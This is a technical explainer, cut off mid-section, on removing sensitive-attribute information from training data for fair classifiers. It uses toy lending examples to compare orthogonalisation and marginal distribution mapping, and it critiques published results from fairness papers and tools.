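# Marginal distribution mapping and orthogonalisation: removing sensitive-attribute information from data before training a classifier

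## Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

Deleting the column that records membership of a group, such as a race, a sex or an age group, often does little to keep membership from influencing a classifier's predictions. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. People therefore turn to methods such as orthogonalisation and marginal distribution mapping, which aim to prevent this influence by altering the data before training. Orthogonalisation subtracts from each recorded value the part that group membership predicts linearly. Marginal distribution mapping replaces each value with the value at the same within-group rank in a distribution common to all groups.

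A bank wants to automate its loan decisions. For each past applicant, it has a sensitive attribute S, which predictions should not depend on; features A, the other facts the classifier uses to make predictions; and an outcome Y, the past decision the classifier learns to predict. In this example, the only feature is yearly income in thousands, and there are two groups of equal size. Incomes are 20, 30 and 40 in group 0, and 40, 60 and 80 in group 1. The groups differ in average income (30 and 60) and in spread, with neighbouring incomes 10 apart in group 0 and 20 apart in group 1.

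Suppose that the bank's loan officers approved everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, regardless of income. The bank deletes S and trains a classifier on income alone. The rule "approve above 40" matches five of the six past decisions, missing only the group 1 applicant who earns 40. So a classifier with no access to S reproduces most of a policy based only on S.

Suppose instead that the officers ignored S and approved every income of 40 or more. A classifier trained on their decisions approves all of group 1 and a third of group 0. The approval rates now differ because the groups' incomes differ, not because the officers were prejudiced. Whether a lender ought to remove such a difference is a separate and harder question, but deleting S does not remove it.

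Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, use a loan model in which race affects approval both directly and through income. The log-odds of approval are β₀ + βₐA + βₛS, where A is income and S is 1 for the advantaged race. The coefficient βₛ measures the direct effect of race, and the parameter λₐ shifts the log income of the advantaged group. Setting βₛ to zero removes only the direct effect. As long as λₐ and βₐ are positive, the advantaged group still earns more and is approved more often. Even if both groups had the same average log income, a wider spread of log income in the advantaged group would raise its average income, and with it its approval rate, because incomes in the model are skewed to the right.

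### Proxies

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that partly or wholly reveals the sensitive attribute. Income is the proxy in the toy bank. Sharma (2026), writing from inside the lending industry in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. Sometimes several features reveal the attribute only when combined. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts the name on a CV, which can reveal gender by itself, with a person's browsing history, where the evidence lies in the combination. The postal code is the classic proxy because lenders and other businesses once used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race to refuse service, a practice known as redlining. An automated system can produce the same result without anyone intending it. In an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*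 (2025), a bank's training data contain nothing about skin colour, but the system learns that people from one postal code tend to default, and that postal code correlates with skin colour.

A feature can be a proxy for S without correlating strongly with it overall. Sharma describes a feature that equals 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If there are two groups of 500 people and the feature equals 1 for ten members of one group, its correlation with group membership is only about 0.1, but it identifies the group of those ten people with certainty. A flexible classifier can single out such values. Screening features by their correlation with S can miss this kind of proxy, and correlation is roughly what orthogonalisation works on.

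Kamiran and Calders (2011) tested the effect of deleting S in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They trained a decision tree (a classifier made of successive yes-or-no splits) on four datasets, with and without S, and measured the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Dataset | Gap with S, in percentage points | Gap after deleting S | Change |
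|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 | −16.99 |
| US communities and crime | 40.14 | 38.07 | −2.07 |
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 | −1.77 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 | +0.17 |

In the Dutch data, where the task was to predict who holds a prestigious occupation and S was sex, deleting S halved the gap. In the other three datasets, deletion barely changed the gap. It even grew slightly in the US census data, where the task was to predict who earns over $50,000 and S was again sex. The results presumably differ because the remaining columns encode more about S in some datasets than in others. The US data, for example, include a "relationship" column with the values "husband" and "wife".

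*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that simply dropping the protected attributes outperformed explicit fairness interventions. But its loan data were synthetic, and the paper suggests that their features may be less correlated with the protected attributes than real ones are. Deletion works when few of the remaining features are proxies for the deleted attributes, which a lender cannot assume.

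One could also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders used this as their baseline, removing S and then the features most correlated with it, one after another. The gap shrank, but accuracy typically fell too, because a proxy is often a useful predictor. Sharma gives the example of the length of a person's credit history, which helps in judging credit risk but is also a proxy for age. Deleting the column removes both kinds of information. The two methods instead aim to alter the column so that it carries less information about S but keeps the rest.

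### Measures of group fairness

To say whether an alteration helped, one needs a measure, and researchers use several that do not agree.

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. At a cut-off of 40, the toy bank approves one in three applicants from group 0 and all of group 1, so it misses demographic parity by 67 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders's gap is also the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

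US employment law uses a version based on a ratio. "Disparate impact" means that a selection process looks neutral but produces widely different outcomes for different groups. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power Co., in which the Supreme Court stopped a company from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas as hiring criteria because they tracked race. Under the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. At 90 and 75 per cent the gap is still 15 points, but the ratio is 0.83, which is above it. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it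 is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) simplified the rule to a threshold of 0.8 for any yes-or-no decision, and machine learning papers use that form.

The ratio's legal basis in the United States weakened in 2026. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The statute itself has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact provisions, according to the National Law Review. In credit, a new federal rule ends liability for disparate impact, so unequal approval rates alone no longer make a lender liable, but using neutral criteria as proxies still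 can (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

Equalised odds take the outcome into account by requiring equal true positive rates (here, the share approved among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (the share approved among those who would default). If 80 of 100 applicants in group 1 and 50 of 100 in group 0 would repay, and a lender approves exactly those people, both groups have a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero. Equalised odds hold, but the approval rates of 80 and 50 per cent violate demographic parity. If the lender approved only 40 of the 50 applicants in group 0 who would repay, that group's true positive rate would drop to 80 per cent and equalised odds would fail as well.

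Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction for each person to have the same distribution as it would if their sensitive attribute had been different and their features had changed accordingly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a female student who scores 85 on an admissions test. If her family had raised her as a boy, with the educational resources her brothers received, she would have scored 95. Under counterfactual fairness, her chance of admission is the one she would have had with a 95, which is higher than that of a male student who actually scored 85. Nobody can observe the 95, so it has to be inferred from assumptions about how sex affects schooling and how schooling affects scores. The guarantees that Chen and colleagues prove for the two methods depend on assumptions of this sort.

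### Three places to intervene

Someone who wants to improve a classifier on one of these measures can act before, during or after training. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) calls these approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

In-processing adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the disparity between groups, so that training balances reducing errors against reducing disparity. This requires access to the training procedure and a separate implementation for each kind of model. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. With cut-offs of 30 for group 0 and 60 for group 1, the toy bank would approve two in three applicants from each group, but it would openly apply a different standard to each group when making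 decisions.

Preprocessing methods change the training data, but not always the features. Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants, in which four of the five men and two of the five women received a favourable decision. One of their methods, massaging, changes one woman's label to an acceptance and one man's to a refusal, so that three in five of each group are accepted. Another, reweighing, keeps every label but makes some cases count for more in training, with a weight of 1.5 for each accepted woman and 2 for the refused man. Orthogonalisation and marginal distribution mapping instead change the features, A, and leave the labels, Y, unchanged.

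To measure the effect of a method that alters only the features, one has to train a classifier on the altered features and look at its predictions. Oldfield and colleagues instead scored several datasets before and after preprocessing, without training a classifier. For the method of Feldman and colleagues, the disparate impact ratio on US census data stayed at 0.360, and they concluded that the method has little effect by itself. But they computed the ratio from the labels, which the method does not change, so the ratio would have stayed the same whatever the method did to the features.

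Preprocessing is appealing because it can be used with any classifier. A bank can alter its data once, then use them to train a logistic regression this year and a neural network the next, without modifying either learning algorithm. If the altered features, taken together, contained no information about S, no classifier using only those features could favour a group.

But that condition is hard to meet, and whoever prepares the data has no control over how they are used afterwards. The classifier still learns to predict Y, so if past decisions were biased, it will gain accuracy from any remaining trace of S, including traces found only in combinations of features. A more powerful learner is better at finding these traces. Feldman and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on their altered data, reported that performance differed substantially between them, and called for a systematic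 study of why. Equalised odds are even harder to achieve, because error rates depend on how features relate to outcomes within each group, and removing information about S from the features does not make those relations equal.

### Where the two methods come from

Both operations are much older than the concern with fair classifiers. Orthogonalisation means taking the residuals from a regression. Predicting a variable linearly from group membership and subtracting the prediction leaves a residual that has zero correlation with group membership by construction. Economists used this method to remove trends from time series in the 1930s. Quantile matching is just as familiar in statistics. Exam boards use it to put two versions of a test on one scale, for example by treating the 70th-percentile scores on both versions as equivalent.

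Feldman and colleagues introduced quantile matching to the fairness literature, calling it "repair". They wanted features that nobody could use to tell the groups apart, but they preserved ranks so that a lender or employer could still prefer the stronger applicants within each group. The use of residuals came instead from attempts to estimate what a person's features would have been in another group. Chen and colleagues describe a 2019 method that adds a person's deviation from their own group's average to the other group's average.

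Fair Learning through dAta Preprocessing, a 2022 algorithm, begins with either orthogonalization, which uses residuals, or marginal distribution mapping, which matches ranks. It offers both because orthogonalization makes predictions counterfactually fair only under a strong assumption about how the sensitive attribute S affects the features, while marginal distribution mapping requires a weaker one.

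## Orthogonalisation: subtracting what group membership predicts

Orthogonalisation moves every group to the same average and leaves the rest of each group's distribution alone. Chen and colleagues define it for a categorical S, one that sorts people into a fixed list of groups. If a person in group s has the value a on some feature, the processed value is

a′ = a − E(A | S = s) + E(A),

where E(A | S = s) is the feature's average in that person's group and E(A) is its average over everyone.

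They reach this formula by estimating what a person's value would have been in each group, assuming she would stay the same distance above or below the group's average. They then average the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the data. In the toy bank, an applicant from group 0 who earns 40 is 10 above her group's average of 30. In group 1, where the average is 60, she would have earned 70. The average of 40 and 70 is 55, which the formula gives in one step as 40 − 30 + 45.

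| | Original incomes | Processed incomes | Average after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20, 30, 40 | 35, 45, 55 | 45 |
| Group 1 | 40, 60, 80 | 25, 45, 65 | 45 |

The averages now match, but neighbouring incomes are still 10 apart in group 0 and 20 apart in group 1. High cut-offs therefore favour group 1, which has the wider spread, and low ones favour group 0. If the bank approves processed incomes of 60 or more, it accepts only the top earner in group 1. With a cut-off of 50, it accepts one applicant from each group. With a cut-off of 30, it accepts all of group 0 but only two of the three applicants in group 1.

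### The same operation as a projection

He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, describe the operation geometrically. With n people in the data, a feature is a list of n numbers, or a vector x in n-dimensional space, and so is each sensitive column. Once every column has an average of zero, two columns are uncorrelated exactly when they meet at a right angle, hence the method's name. The closest vector to x at right angles to the sensitive columns is

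r = (I − P)x,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is, and P projects x onto the space that the centred sensitive columns span. In regression terms, Px is the part of x that a linear regression on S predicts, and r is the residual.

In the toy data, the centred membership column is −½ for group 0 and +½ for group 1. Regressing income on that column gives a slope of 30, the gap between the two average incomes, so Px is −15 for group 0 and +15 for group 1. Subtracting Px raises every income in group 0 by 15 and lowers every income in group 1 by 15, which gives the processed incomes in the table.

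The two forms agree for any categorical S, because a regression on group indicators predicts each group's average. Px is therefore E(A | S = s) − E(A), and subtracting it from x gives the group-mean formula. He and colleagues also centre x, so their version of the toy incomes is −10, 0, 10 and −20, 0, 20. Adding back the overall average of 45 makes the two versions identical.

The agreement depends on coding the groups properly. He et al. turn a category with k values into k − 1 yes-or-no columns. With a single column coded 0, 1 and 2, the regression could only fit a straight line through the groups. If three equally large groups had average incomes of 30, 60 and 30, that line would be flat and the method would remove nothing.

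### What least squares guarantees

He et al. prove that ordinary least-squares regression on the processed features gives each feature the same coefficient as regression on the original features and S. The predictions from the processed features are also uncorrelated with S.

Suppose the bank also sets credit limits. Its officers grant everyone half their income and add 10 for members of group 1, so the limits are 10, 15 and 20 in group 0 and 30, 40 and 50 in group 1. A regression on income and S recovers this rule exactly, with a coefficient of 0.5 on income and 10 on S. If the bank deletes S and fits the regression on income alone, the coefficient on income rises to 0.69, because income also acts as a proxy for group membership. If the bank fits the regression on the processed incomes instead, the coefficient is 0.5 again. The predicted limits are then 22.5, 27.5 and 32.5 in group 0 and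 17.5, 27.5 and 37.5 in group 1, and both groups average 27.5.

The proof works because each original feature is its residual plus a weighted sum of the sensitive columns, so a regression on the features and S can be rewritten as a regression on the residuals and S with the same coefficients on the residuals as on the features. The residuals are orthogonal to S, so their least-squares coefficients are the same whether or not the regression includes S. Econometricians call this the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The predictions are uncorrelated with S because they are a constant plus a weighted sum of the residuals, each of which is uncorrelated with S. This is true of any linear predictor that uses the residuals, however its coefficients are chosen.

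According to He and colleagues, the equal coefficients make the processed features easy to interpret. The coefficient of 0.5 describes how limits vary with income among people in the same group, which is usually what an analyst wants to know.

### Where the guarantee stops

A bank that approves or refuses loans applies a cut-off to the linear prediction. If it offers a premium card to everyone with a predicted limit above 35, only the top earner in group 1 gets one, even though the predictions are uncorrelated with S. Zero correlation makes the groups' average predictions equal, but the share of each group above the cut-off can still differ.

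Logistic regression has a similar problem even before anyone applies a cut-off. It computes a linear score and passes it through the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the toy data, the score (a′ − 60)/10 averages −1.5 in both groups, but the average probability of approval is 21 per cent in group 0 and 28 per cent in group 1. The difference arises because group 1's scores are more spread out and the curve is steeper at higher scores in this range, so scores above the average raise the mean probability more than scores below it reduce it.

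Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on chest X-rays in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*. They used a neural network to produce numerical summaries of the images, and a logistic model to predict from those summaries whether each patient had fluid around the lungs. They then tested how far age, sex and race explained the predicted probabilities. Orthogonalising the summaries cut the coefficient on age from 2.237 to 0.453 and the coefficient for Black patients from −0.483 to −0.117, but both remained statistically significant. Their remedy is to train the model under the constraint that its probabilities, rather than its scores, are uncorrelated with the sensitive attributes. This brought both coefficients to about zero (−0.011 and −0.001), but it changes the training procedure and so loses the main convenience of preprocessing.

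The coefficients also generally differ in logistic regression, though He and colleagues found them similar in practice. Logistic regression gives more weight to cases with predicted probabilities near one half, and columns that are orthogonal when all cases have equal weight may not be orthogonal when the weights differ.

The guarantee does not apply to decision trees. In the earlier example, officers approved all of group 1 and nobody in group 0. A logistic regression on the processed incomes gives everyone a 50 per cent probability of approval, because approvals show no trend with processed income. But a tree with two splits can approve processed incomes below 30 or above 60 and refuse those in between. That rule matches five of the six past decisions, as many as the rule "approve above 40" matched on the raw incomes.

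Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018), in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, acknowledge that models that are nonlinear in the features can still depend on the group. As a partial fix, they add products of features as extra columns before processing. With COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants used to predict re-arrest within two years, this gave 64 columns. A linear model can then use those products without its score becoming correlated with S, but a tree can still build combinations of its own.

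### Partial removal and more complicated sensitive attributes

Full removal usually costs some accuracy, so most versions of the method include a setting for removal strength. With strength α, the processed feature is

(1 − α)x + αr,

so α = 0 leaves the data unchanged and α = 1 removes all correlation with S. He and colleagues count the other way: their λ is 0 for full removal and 1 for raw data.

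The strength setting scales the covariance with S exactly, but the gap in predictions does not shrink in the same proportion. At a strength of 0.5, the gap between the toy groups' average incomes falls from 30 to 15. When the bank refits its regression for credit limits, the coefficient on income rises from 0.69 to 0.79, which partly offsets the smaller income gap. The gap in average predicted limits therefore falls from 20.7 to 11.9, or by 43 per cent rather than 50. He and colleagues note that their theorem on coefficients holds only for full removal.

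The projection form also handles continuous attributes, which have no group averages to subtract. If income rises by 1 for each year of age and the average applicant is 40, the method takes 10 from the income of a 50-year-old and adds 10 to that of a 30-year-old. It removes only the linear part of the relationship. If incomes rose until middle age and then fell by as much, the fitted line could be flat, and the method would leave the data unchanged. Adding age squared as another sensitive column would let the method remove that particular curve.

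The method can handle several attributes at once, with one or more columns for each. He and colleagues see this as a major advantage over methods that estimate a separate distribution for every group. Ten yes-or-no attributes make ten columns but 1,024 groups, many of which would contain few people or none. However, separate columns can miss differences between combinations of attributes. Suppose two attributes divide people into four equally large groups, with average incomes of 40 for those who have both attributes or neither, and 50 for those who have exactly one. The average is 45 with or without each attribute, so the method changes nothing, and the gap of 10 between the combined groups remains. Removing it requires an additional column for the combination.

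Computing time is rarely an obstacle. It grows in proportion to the number of people and the number of features, and with the square of the number of sensitive columns. He and colleagues processed the Adult dataset of US census income data, with about 45,000 people, 103 features and one sensitive attribute, in under 200 milliseconds.

### Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover

A widely available implementation is CorrelationRemover in Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit. It centres the sensitive columns, regresses each of the other features on them by least squares, and replaces each feature with

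Z* = Z − (S − s̄)W,

where s̄ holds the averages of the sensitive columns and W the regression weights. It then drops the sensitive columns and blends Z* with the original data according to a parameter alpha, which is 1 by default and means full removal. Because the tool centres S but not Z, it keeps each feature's overall average. On the toy incomes, it returns exactly the 35, 45, 55 and 25, 45, 65 of the group-mean formula.

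The tool learns W from the training data and applies it to new cases, so whoever uses it must also supply S for every new applicant. If the groups' averages have shifted since training, the new features will not be exactly uncorrelated with S.

The worked example in Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide uses hospital records of diabetes patients. The developers first discard every race indicator except the one for African American patients. They then remove the correlation between that indicator and three features: time in hospital, earlier inpatient days and Medicare coverage. Removing this correlation equalises the averages of African American patients and everyone else, but any differences among the other races remain.

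The developers warn that zero correlation does not imply independence, and they expect the tool to work best with linear and generalised linear models. Logistic regression is a generalised linear model, but the X-ray results show that the guarantee of zero correlation applies to its score, not to its predicted probability.

*Trusting Fair Data* (2024) criticises the tool for turning discrete features, such as yes-or-no answers, into continuous ones. Suppose that 40 per cent of group 0 and 80 per cent of an equally large group 1 own a home. After processing, the values 0 and 1 become 0.2 and 1.2 in group 0, and −0.2 and 0.8 in group 1. The group averages now match, but each of the four values occurs in only one group. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, found that models could recover S after this processing with up to 100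 per cent accuracy.

Kenfack and colleagues also credit the Correlation Remover to Feldman and colleagues, although they ran Fairlearn's code. Feldman and colleagues' method is the quantile-based repair, which another Python library, skfair, calls DisparateImpactRemover. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) correctly lists the two as separate techniques. The mix-up can mislead anyone comparing studies, because a poor result for one method is not evidence about the other.

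### Orthogonal to Bias

Shuyi Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, combine orthogonalisation with data compression. (Haoyu Chen, of the 2022 paper, is a different person.) Their method is meant for continuous sensitive attributes and for handling several attributes at once. It adapts a method that Aliverti and colleagues designed for tables with many columns, such as brain scans with 2,278 measurements for each of about 1,000 people.

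Let A be the table of centred features and S the centred sensitive columns. Orthogonal to Bias looks for a new table Ã that solves

minimise ‖A − Ã‖² subject to SᵀÃ = 0 and rank(Ã) ≤ k.

The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared changes over every cell of the table. The condition SᵀÃ = 0 makes every processed column uncorrelated with every sensitive column. The limit on the rank means that all the columns of Ã must be weighted sums of k underlying patterns. The published solution first finds the k patterns that best reproduce A, using a singular value decomposition, and rebuilds the table from them as Aₖ. It then subtracts what S predicts:

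Ã = (I − P)Aₖ.

If k equals the number of features, Aₖ is simply A, and Orthogonal to Bias is ordinary orthogonalisation.

For smaller k, the formula does not always give the smallest change, contrary to what both teams claim. For example, four people, two in each group, might have the values −10, −10, 10, 10 on one feature and −1, 1, −1, 1 on another. With k = 1, the decomposition keeps the first feature because it varies more. That feature consists entirely of the group difference, so the subtraction then leaves a table of zeros, a total squared change of 404. Keeping only the second feature also meets both conditions, but it changes the table by 400 and preserves some information. Subtracting first and compressing afterwards gives this better result.

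Chen and Zhu also offer a sparse variant, which limits the size of the weights in each pattern so that many become zero. They intend it for data with more features than people, where the ordinary decomposition can be unstable.

#### The assumption about the data

Chen and Zhu's first version, from March 2024, assumes that the features and the sensitive attributes are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, uncorrelated variables are independent, so any predictor that uses only the features is counterfactually fair. They argue that the assumption applies broadly because analysts often standardise their data to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. But standardising only shifts and rescales a column, so an attribute with two values still has two values afterwards and isn't normal.

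The June 2025 version replaces normality with the weaker assumption that the data follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution and others with heavier tails. Uncorrelated elliptical variables need not be independent, so removing correlation guarantees only that the features' averages do not vary with S. The main theorem therefore covers only predictors whose average output depends on the features' averages alone, such as linear ones, and only as the sample grows large. For predictors in general, Chen and Zhu still need normality. A yes-or-no attribute such as sex fits neither assumption, so the theorems do not cover their experiments with such attributes.

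#### Experiments with categorical attributes

Chen and Zhu compared logistic regressions on COMPAS (with race as S), Adult (with sex as S) and simulated loan decisions with three racial groups. They used the sparse variant for Adult. They report accuracy and AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Their counterfactual metric is the average change in a person's predicted score when the person's group is switched, so lower is fairer. The last three columns of the table show models trained on the processed features alone.

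| Data | Measure | S included | S deleted | Orthogonalisation | Marginal distribution mapping | Orthogonal to Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Accuracy (%) | 57.4 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 56.7 |
| | AUC | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.693 | 0.702 | 0.674 |
| | Counterfactual metric | 0.2274 | 0.1406 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 | 0.0065 |
| Adult | Accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 76.0 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| | AUC | 0.813 | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.781 |
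| | Counterfactual metric | 0.2779 | 0.2338 | 0.0228 | 0.0228 | 0.0600 |
| Simulated loans | Accuracy (%) | 66.2 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| | AUC | 0.946 | 0.899 | 0.584 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| | Counterfactual metric | 0.6291 | 0.3906 | 0.0032 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |

All three methods cut the counterfactual metric far below what deleting S achieves. Chen and Zhu conclude that their method, Orthogonal to Bias, has the best overall balance, but the results only partly support this. It has the highest accuracy of the three on every dataset, by more than half a point on COMPAS and the simulated loans but by only 0.03 points on Adult before rounding. However, it has the lowest AUC on COMPAS, and its counterfactual metric on Adult is more than twice as high as the others'.

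The COMPAS comparison has a more basic problem. The data have five features, and Chen and Zhu set k to 5, so their method and ordinary orthogonalisation should produce the same transformed data, up to a constant. The differences between the two methods' results must come from something else, perhaps how they scaled the data or trained the classifiers. If so, gaps of this size elsewhere in the results table may not reflect the methods either.

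They also report near-perfect scores on "equal opportunity", by which they mean that two people with the same features get the same prediction whatever their group. They reason that the predictor sees only processed features. But the processing uses S. In the toy bank, an income of 40 becomes 55 in group 0 and 25 in group 1, so two applicants who earn the same would get different predictions.

#### Experiments with continuous attributes

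To test a continuous attribute, Chen and Zhu predicted violent crime rates in US communities, with the share of one ethnic group as S. Deleting S gave a mean squared error of 0.471 and a counterfactual metric of 0.247. Orthogonal to Bias improved these to 0.453 and 0.105. An adversarial method, which penalises a neural network during training when a second network can link its predictions to S, improved them further, to 0.451 and 0.007, but took about twice as long to train (132 seconds against 69).

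They also simulated car insurance prices from normal distributions, so that the data would satisfy their assumption. In theory the metric should then fall to about zero, but it fell only to 0.131, from 0.142 when S was just deleted. Either the processing left some information about S in the data, or the metric is unreliable, since it depends on a model's estimate of each person's counterfactual features.

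The choice of k mattered more than Chen and Zhu suggest. They expected a lower k to make predictions fairer but less accurate. On COMPAS, cutting k from 5 to 3 lowered accuracy from 56.7 to 54.2 per cent and also nearly doubled the counterfactual metric, from 0.0065 to 0.0129. On the crime data, which have 121 features, values of k between 90 and 120 gave errors of about 0.42 and metrics of about 0.03, both better than in their main result. They list k as 4 for that main result and 20 for the insurance data, but the insurance data have only four features, so they probably swapped the two numbers. Either value would compress the 121 crime features heavily, which seems to have hurt the main result.

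The first version also tested Orthogonal to Bias on law students, predicting first-year grades with race as S. The method reduced the average correlation between features and race from 0.30 to 0. Its typical error was 0.18, compared with 0.86 when race was deleted. It is hard to see how subtracting group averages could reduce the error nearly fivefold, and the 2025 version omits the result.

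## Marginal distribution mapping: same rank, common distribution

Orthogonalisation gives the toy groups the same average income but leaves incomes more spread out in group 1, so some cut-offs still favour one group. Marginal distribution mapping removes this and any other difference in the shape of a feature's distribution. It keeps each person's rank within their group and gives people of the same rank the same value, whichever group they belong to.

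### From value to rank and back

The mapping uses two functions for each group. The distribution function Fₛ turns a value into a rank, where Fₛ(a) is the share of group s with a value of a or less. Two of the three people in group 0 earn 30 or less, so F₀(30) = 2/3. The inverse function Fₛ⁻¹ turns a rank back into a value, where Fₛ⁻¹(r) is the lowest value a for which Fₛ(a) is at least r. In group 1, F₁⁻¹(2/3) = 60.

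Chen and colleagues define the mapping in three steps. Find the person's rank r in their own group, read off the value at that rank in every group, and average those values, weighting each by its group's share of the data:

a′ = Σₛ P(S = s) Fₛ⁻¹(r).

| Rank in own group | Income in group 0 | Income in group 1 | Processed income in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 2/3 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
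| 1 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

If group 1 were twice as large as group 0, its incomes would count double and the processed incomes would be 33.3, 50 and 66.7.

Subtracting group averages turned the same data into 35, 45, 55 and 25, 45, 65. Both methods give each group an average of 45, but only the mapping makes the two lists identical, so any cut-off accepts the same number of people from each group. The methods agree when the groups differ only by a constant. If group 1 had earned 50, 60 and 70, both methods would have produced 35, 45 and 55 for each group.

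Because the two groups now have identical lists of incomes, a decision tree also cannot get around the mapping as it got around orthogonalisation. When the officers approved all of group 1 and nobody in group 0, a tree could match five of their six decisions from the orthogonalised incomes. After the mapping, each income belongs to one approved and one refused applicant, so no classifier that uses income alone can match more than three. The drawback is greater when the officers ignored S and approved every income of 40 or more, because a classifier can match all six of those decisions from the raw incomes but at most four from the mapped ones.

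Like orthogonalisation, the mapping requires S for every new applicant, and it gives different values to people in different groups who earn the same. For example, an income of 40 becomes 60 in group 0 and 30 in group 1. The mapping is called marginal because it transforms each feature separately, so the relationships between features can still differ between groups.

### The median version

The repair that Feldman and colleagues proposed eight years earlier differs in the last step, where it takes the median of the groups' values at each rank instead of the weighted mean. One unusual group therefore has less effect on the result. If three equally large groups have incomes of 20, 40 and 90 at some rank, the repaired income is 40 with the median and 50 with the mean.

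With two groups, the median is the midpoint between their values, regardless of group size. Suppose group 0 made up 90 per cent of the bank's applicants. The weighted mean would give top earners 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44, close to what most of them earn, while the median would still give them 60.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented test scores that follow bell curves. Women average 550 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. Feldman and colleagues place these scores at the 95th percentile, but they are closer to the 98th. Subtracting each group's average and adding back the overall average, which is 475 if the groups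 are equally large, would instead give the man 575 and the woman 675. A woman who scored 500 receives 437.5 after repair, compared with 625 for a man with the same original score.

People can be ranked within groups defined by something that correlates with the sensitive attribute, instead of by the attribute itself. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to a Texas law that admits the top ten per cent of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law ranks students within their school, and the school a student attends correlates with race.

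### Why the median, and why the mean

Any common target distribution would make the groups' distributions equal. For example, one could replace every income with its rank within its group. The choice of target affects accuracy, since a target further from the original data distorts the data more. The choice matters less for a decision tree than for a linear model, which uses the distances between values as well as their order. A tree uses only the order, so it can make the same splits under any target that preserves the ranks.

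Feldman and colleagues chose the median because it minimises the total earth mover's distance from the target to the groups. This distance treats a distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into another, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For values on a line, the cheapest plan sends the lowest value to the lowest, the next to the next, and so on. The distance is therefore the average gap between values of the same rank:

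d(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| du.

Between the toy groups it is (20 + 30 + 40)/3 = 30. Because the total is an average over ranks, we can choose the best target at each rank separately. That target is the median of the groups' values, since the median has the smallest total distance to a set of numbers. For incomes of 20, 40 and 90, the median of 40 gives a total of 20 + 0 + 50 = 70, while the mean of 50 gives 30 + 10 + 40 = 80. The medians rise with rank because every group's values do, so together they form a valid distribution.

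This argument does not single out the midpoint when there are only two groups. The toy groups' top incomes are 40 and 80, and every target between them gives the same total change of 40.

The common distribution can also be built by taking the mean of the groups' values at each rank, weighted by group size. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* that this gives the groups' Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared transport distances to the groups. Unlike the median, this distribution is unique even for two groups.

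They also argue that using the barycentre as the target protects accuracy. Their theorem bounds how much the lowest achievable error rate can rise when a classifier receives the processed features instead of the original features and S. The bound is proportional to the distance the mapping moves people's features and to K, the fastest rate at which the chance of a favourable outcome changes with the features within a group. The barycentre minimises this distance, and so the bound.

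However, the theorem cannot hold as stated. If officers approve everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, the chance of approval does not vary with income within either group, so K and the ceiling can both be arbitrarily close to zero. Yet a classifier with access to S makes no errors, while the best classifier on the mapped incomes gets half the cases wrong. The proof fails because it compares the processed features with a rule that still uses S. The argument works if outcomes depend on the features in the same way in every group.

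### Partial repair

Feldman and colleagues offer two forms of partial repair, both controlled by a removal strength λ.

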